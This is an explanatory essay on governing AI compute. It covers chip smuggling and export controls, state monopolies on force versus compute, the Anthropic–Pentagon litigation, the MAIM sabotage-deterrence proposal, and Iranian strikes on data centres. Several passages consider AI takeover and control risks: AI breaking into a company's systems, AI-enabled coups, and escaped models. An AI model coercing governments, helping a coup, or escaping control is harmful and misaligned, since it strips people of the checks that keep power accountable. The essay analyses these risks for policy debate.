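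Chips from outside the controlled supply chain limit enforcement more directly. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). That source is a former congressman's column against new export controls, so the figure calls for some caution. Based on the speeds Rahman lists, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60 per cent of the H100's computing power and the older 910B about a third. Depending on the mix, 572,000 of them would equal between 185,000 and 350,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling averages the equivalent of about 165,000 H100s per half-year in 2024 and 2025. Huawei may therefore already supply China with more compute than smugglers did.

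No American registry or location check covers these chips. The United States can only slow their production, chiefly by restricting the machines that make them. The Match Act, another bill in the defence package, would have American officials negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan over sales of these machines to China, and then impose controls on foreign companies. ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

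### Punishing a rule-breaker and dealing with a rival

Most detection methods assume that the inspected party wants to appear innocent. Shavit designed his scheme for a "covert adversary", someone who will cheat only if the cheating can stay hidden. The description fits a smuggler or a company with a licence to lose. Better registries, more investigators and heavier fines would help against both.

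China's government openly rejects US export controls on chips, and Epoch AI notes that selling the controlled chips is legal inside China. American prosecutors can charge a dealer in California, but Chinese police will not arrest a dealer in Shenzhen who has broken no local law. More detection would tell Washington more about this trade but give it no power to stop the sales. To do that, Washington would have to persuade Beijing, pay it, deny it supplies or deter it.

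Persuasion works best when each side gets the same assurance. Under the START treaties, Russia and the United States let each other's inspectors examine their missiles. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that rivals could jointly build and guard neutral data centres for sensitive computing. The board also warns that even the location or size of a country's compute might reveal strategic secrets. Experts disagree widely about whether hardware could verify a state's claims, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

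*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests requiring only that tampering leave traces inspectors can find, which is more achievable than making the hardware unbreakable. A state that owns a chip can probably defeat its protections, given enough time and equipment, but doing so for thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. This standard could reassure governments that have agreed to inspections, but it does nothing about a government that has not agreed to them.

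Access to chips could be an incentive to comply. Shavit suggests that the United States might lift some export controls if China could prove it was using advanced chips only for agreed purposes. But when Washington offered to license sales of H200s, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the offer does not appear to have changed China's drive to make its own chips. China would probably want more than permission to buy an older American chip. It might want access to chipmaking machines, for example.

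Denying supplies puts pressure on a rival but also encourages it to find replacements. A *Townhall* column cites the example of communications satellites, which Congress put under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American control. The column attributes a similar shift in China to chip controls, but Tang and Tran's finding suggests that selling more chips would not reverse it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a theoretical model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own development and lax ones let smuggling continue.

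Deterrence depends on how much the other government has to lose. The threat of losing Nvidia's next chips was enough to deter Malaysia. China can respond to such a threat by restricting critical minerals, so each side has reason to hold back.

Even if work began now, estimated development times suggest that off-switches and other controls built into chips could not be in wide use before about 2032. If China can meet its own need for chips by then, it will not have to buy chips with these controls. An offer of American chips in exchange for inspections is therefore likely to be worth more to China now than when the technology to verify compliance is ready.

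## How control of compute differs from control of force

Governments already hold a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force, and few people dispute it. Max Weber's 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* defined the state as the community that successfully claims this monopoly within a territory. Private people may still use force, but only where the law allows it, as when a nightclub's guards throw out a violent customer or someone fights off an attacker. Because the claim must succeed, a government that has lost a province to a militia is not the state there in Weber's sense.

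A state could hold a similar monopoly over large-scale compute without owning any chips, by requiring its permission for every large training run on its territory. ControlAI's licensing proposal would do this in the United Kingdom. The state's monopoly would be much stronger if it also owned all the large clusters.

### Should the state have a monopoly?

The argument for a state monopoly over compute is that the state may need one to keep its monopoly of force. People obey the police partly because no private group is stronger. If an advanced model could disable an army's networks or a country's electricity supply, the company that controlled it could coerce a government without owning any weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would not leave superintelligence to start-ups, just as it had not left them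 the atomic bomb. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that models can break into a company's systems. Overpowering a state would be far harder, so the argument depends on a forecast that models will become capable of it.

Opponents answer that compute is also a means of speech, science and trade. Newspapers use it to translate documents and laboratories use it to design drugs. Printing also served these purposes, and from 1662 England required printers to have a licence for what they published, partly because the government feared that pamphlets would revive the rebellions of the civil war. Parliament let the law lapse in 1695, and the state survived. The comparison is limited because a pamphlet can do harm only through its readers, while an AI system might attack a power station directly.

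A monopoly could also make the state more dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems that could do the soldiers' work would remove that check. A government that owned all the large-scale compute could then use its weapons without anyone else's consent.

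The fear of a private company stronger than the police and the fear of a coup may both be well founded. The first justifies a public power to forbid certain training runs, but not making the state the only owner of large clusters. The danger of a coup counts most heavily against such a state monopoly.

### Six points of comparison

| Question | Armed force | Large-scale compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally owns the means? | The state | Companies, mainly a few American ones |
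| Does ordinary use harm anyone? | Yes, it injures or threatens someone | Usually not, apart from the strain on power and water |
| Can someone use it from abroad? | Yes, but a missile or soldier has to cross the border | Yes, by renting it over a network |
| How fast can a decision be reversed? | A commander can call off an attack, but not undo one | A provider can disconnect or reconnect a customer within minutes |
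| Can the product be copied and outlive the control? | No, a state has to build each weapon | Yes, at almost no cost |
| What tradition of law exists? | Centuries of rules on war and policing | Controls on AI chips since 2022 and compute thresholds since 2023 |

A government that already has the tanks only has to keep them to maintain its monopoly on force, but to monopolise compute it would have to regulate or take hardware that companies have bought. In the United States, the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes.

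The law forbids force unless an exception applies, because each use hurts or frightens someone. Most computing hurts nobody, so the government has to justify restricting it, as supporters of a right to compute argue.

Remote use is a problem for any monopoly on compute modelled on Weber's monopoly on force, which applies within a territory. A British company refused a licence at home could rent chips in Norway and bring the finished model back.

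Stopping a training run by mistake does relatively little damage, because the developer can resume from its last saved version. OpenAI lost 11 days in its autumn pause but kept its models. A government can therefore stop a run on weaker evidence than it would need for an air strike, where a mistake can kill people.

Permitting a run by mistake is hard to correct because the resulting model can be copied quickly. The published weights of DeepSeek's V3 are about 671 billion numbers. At one byte each, they fit on a one-terabyte drive and can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about an hour and a half. Once a dangerous model has spread, control of compute loses much of its value, whereas a state controls weapons for as long as it keeps custody of them.

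Until 1996, United States export rules classed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside weapons. After lawsuits and complaints from businesses, the government moved commercial encryption to its ordinary trade controls and relaxed those in 2000. Controls on advanced AI chips may last longer, because very few companies can make the chips, whereas foreign programmers could write encryption software themselves.

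### One president and many owners

Authority over nuclear weapons is the clearest example of a single chain of command. In the United States only the president can order their use. The president would normally consult advisers, but neither they nor Congress can veto the order. An officer at the Pentagon checks the president's identity against a code on a card. The command centre then sends an encrypted message to the crews, who check that it is genuine. At a missile launch centre, two officers must act together. Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps anyone from arming them without the right code.

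This system specifies who may permit the use of every warhead in the American stockpile, which contained about 3,700 in 2023. Nobody has that authority over compute. At the imagined data centre in Johor, two host governments, two foreign powers, an owner and a customer could each give some orders, but none could give permission on behalf of all the others.

A chip that needs a digital licence would work much like a warhead with a permissive action link. But the American government owns all the warheads it locks, whereas companies would own the chips, which far outnumber warheads.

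The US president alone can order a nuclear strike, but whether one person should have that power is disputed. Since 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed requiring Congress to declare war before a president can launch a first nuclear strike. Defenders of sole authority usually argue that incoming missiles might leave only minutes to respond. A frontier training run takes weeks, so a government has time to involve a regulator, a court and other countries, except when it must shut down an escaped model in an emergency.

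### Anthropic and the Department of War

Control of force and control of AI overlap when an army uses a commercial model. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

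The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The department also denied wanting the uses Anthropic refused to support. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as WFMD reports. If so, the dispute was mainly about who should set the limits.

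A supplier that rules out certain uses in advance does not command anyone. The army can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The supplier would come much closer to sharing command if it approved operations one by one. Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, claims that Anthropic's leaders proposed something like this in December 2025 by saying the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Even on Michael's account, the call would have loosened a restriction already in the contract.

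On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. In March the Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, with opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, given it no proper hearing and misused a law aimed at saboteurs. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic's services, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

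The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority did not question Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

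The two courts also drew different conclusions from Anthropic's technical position. Judge Lin found that the company cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The government had dropped its contrary claim by the time of the appeal ruling. The appeal majority still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing. That worry applies to every supplier of such models, and Judge Lin recorded the government's concession that Anthropic's models are no riskier in this respect than others.

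The developer influences a military model mainly during training. A government that wanted complete control would have to train its own model and have enough compute to do so.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Seventeen former security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company could promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to blacklisting.

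On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. For now, Anthropic cannot supply the department, but it can work with other agencies. MeriTalk reports that defence contractors may use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

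The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". He is right about who should decide when to use force, but that doesn't mean the government may punish a company for refusing to help. The United States defends its chip controls partly on the grounds that sellers are free to set terms, and Anthropic claimed the same freedom.

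### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way for states to restrain one another without a common authority. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their reasoning has three steps:

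1. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival.
2. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres.
3. A state that expected this response would not make the attempt.

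Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to build data centres away from cities, allow inspections that could prevent false alarms, and make clear how they would escalate.

Under MAIM no one can authorise a training run, but any state capable of sabotage can veto one. A state's say would therefore depend on its ability to attack rather than on how many of its people were at risk. The United States and China would each have a veto, as they would on the council in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Malaysia and Brazil probably would not have one, because they could not credibly threaten an American data centre.

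Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, pointed out in 2025 that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM calls for an attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability. The forecaster Peter Wildeford questioned in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, also from 2025, whether states could see enough of a rival's progress or be confident that sabotage would succeed. An attempt at superintelligence may look like ordinary commercial training from outside, so it could be much harder to recognise than a missile launch. If the developer has copies of the model elsewhere, destroying a data centre would only delay the project.

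An attack may strengthen the project it targets. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in a 2011 study that Iraq began a larger, secret effort to build a nuclear weapon after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. An attack could also lead to retaliation. If China bombed a data centre in Tennessee, the United States would probably strike back, with a risk of nuclear war.

Supporters can reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty. A government may hold back if it thinks sabotage is likely, since a delay of several months could make it lose the lead. This argument is persuasive while a frontier run needs a huge, visible site, but less so as better algorithms and distributed training make projects easier to hide. The proposal also needs rivals to agree on which projects would provoke an attack, or each might strike because of a misunderstanding. If they agreed on that and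 accepted inspections, they would have settled much of what a treaty would need to contain.

### Would the United Nations Charter allow an attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against other states. The two recognised exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence against an armed attack. A state that wanted to bomb a data centre to stop a training run would have to argue that an attack was about to follow.

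Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that will last for weeks and may produce a dangerous model does not meet that test, because there is time to negotiate or go to the Security Council.

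The closest precedent is Israel's attack on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that, like a large data centre, had peaceful uses as well as a possible dangerous one. Israel argued that it had to destroy the reactor before Iraq could use it to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

If a member broke a treaty limit on AI training, the others could suspend trade or other obligations, but international law does not allow them to use force in response to the breach alone.

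The Charter also limits what states can threaten under MAIM. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that if using force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to use it is unlawful too. Threats to bomb a rival's data centre would therefore usually be illegal even if nobody carried them out. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by legal experts, treats cyberattacks that physically damage equipment as uses of force, but the law is less clear about those that only corrupt a training run's data.

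Force could be a lawful response if a government used a model to carry out a cyberattack as destructive as a bombing, for instance by making aircraft crash. The victim might then target the data centre running the model, if doing so was necessary and proportionate. The attack would justify this, whether or not anyone had authorised the training run.

### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

Iran attacked data centres in March 2026, but not to stop a training run. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with drones and missiles against the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and other Gulf states, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. On 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

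Reports differ about a third site, in Bahrain. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) counts it among the sites Iran struck. Amazon said in a statement, reported in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), that a drone landed nearby and damaged it. Amazon is the better source for damage to its own building. Tom’s Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed targeting the company's cloud infrastructure. It also cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, as calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

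The strikes shut down two of the three groups of data centres that make up Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates. Customers lost banking, payment, ride-hailing and food-delivery services. The American military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

That information matters legally because the laws of war allow attacks only on objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. Even then, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive. The American military's use of AWS does not show that these buildings were used for military work, so the public evidence is not enough to justify the attacks.

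The strikes support one assumption behind MAIM, that a state can disable large data centres with drones. They are weak evidence for the rest of MAIM because Iran was already at war, the sites were within easy range, and no report links the damage to the loss of a frontier model. The data centres were in the Emirates and Bahrain, so the host states and their residents suffered from an attack on an American company's property.

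### The Shenzhen talks

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also described the agreement more broadly, as covering "any military decisions" by AI. The narrower version might allow a drone to choose its own targets after an officer had launched the operation, while the broader one might not.

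The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. President Biden and Xi had already made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

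Neither side announced a limit on training AI models. Under a promise to keep humans involved in military action, each president keeps a power he already has over his own forces. To limit training, both governments would have to restrain companies, give up a possible advantage and let someone check that they had done so. In the interview where he described the agreement, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead over China.
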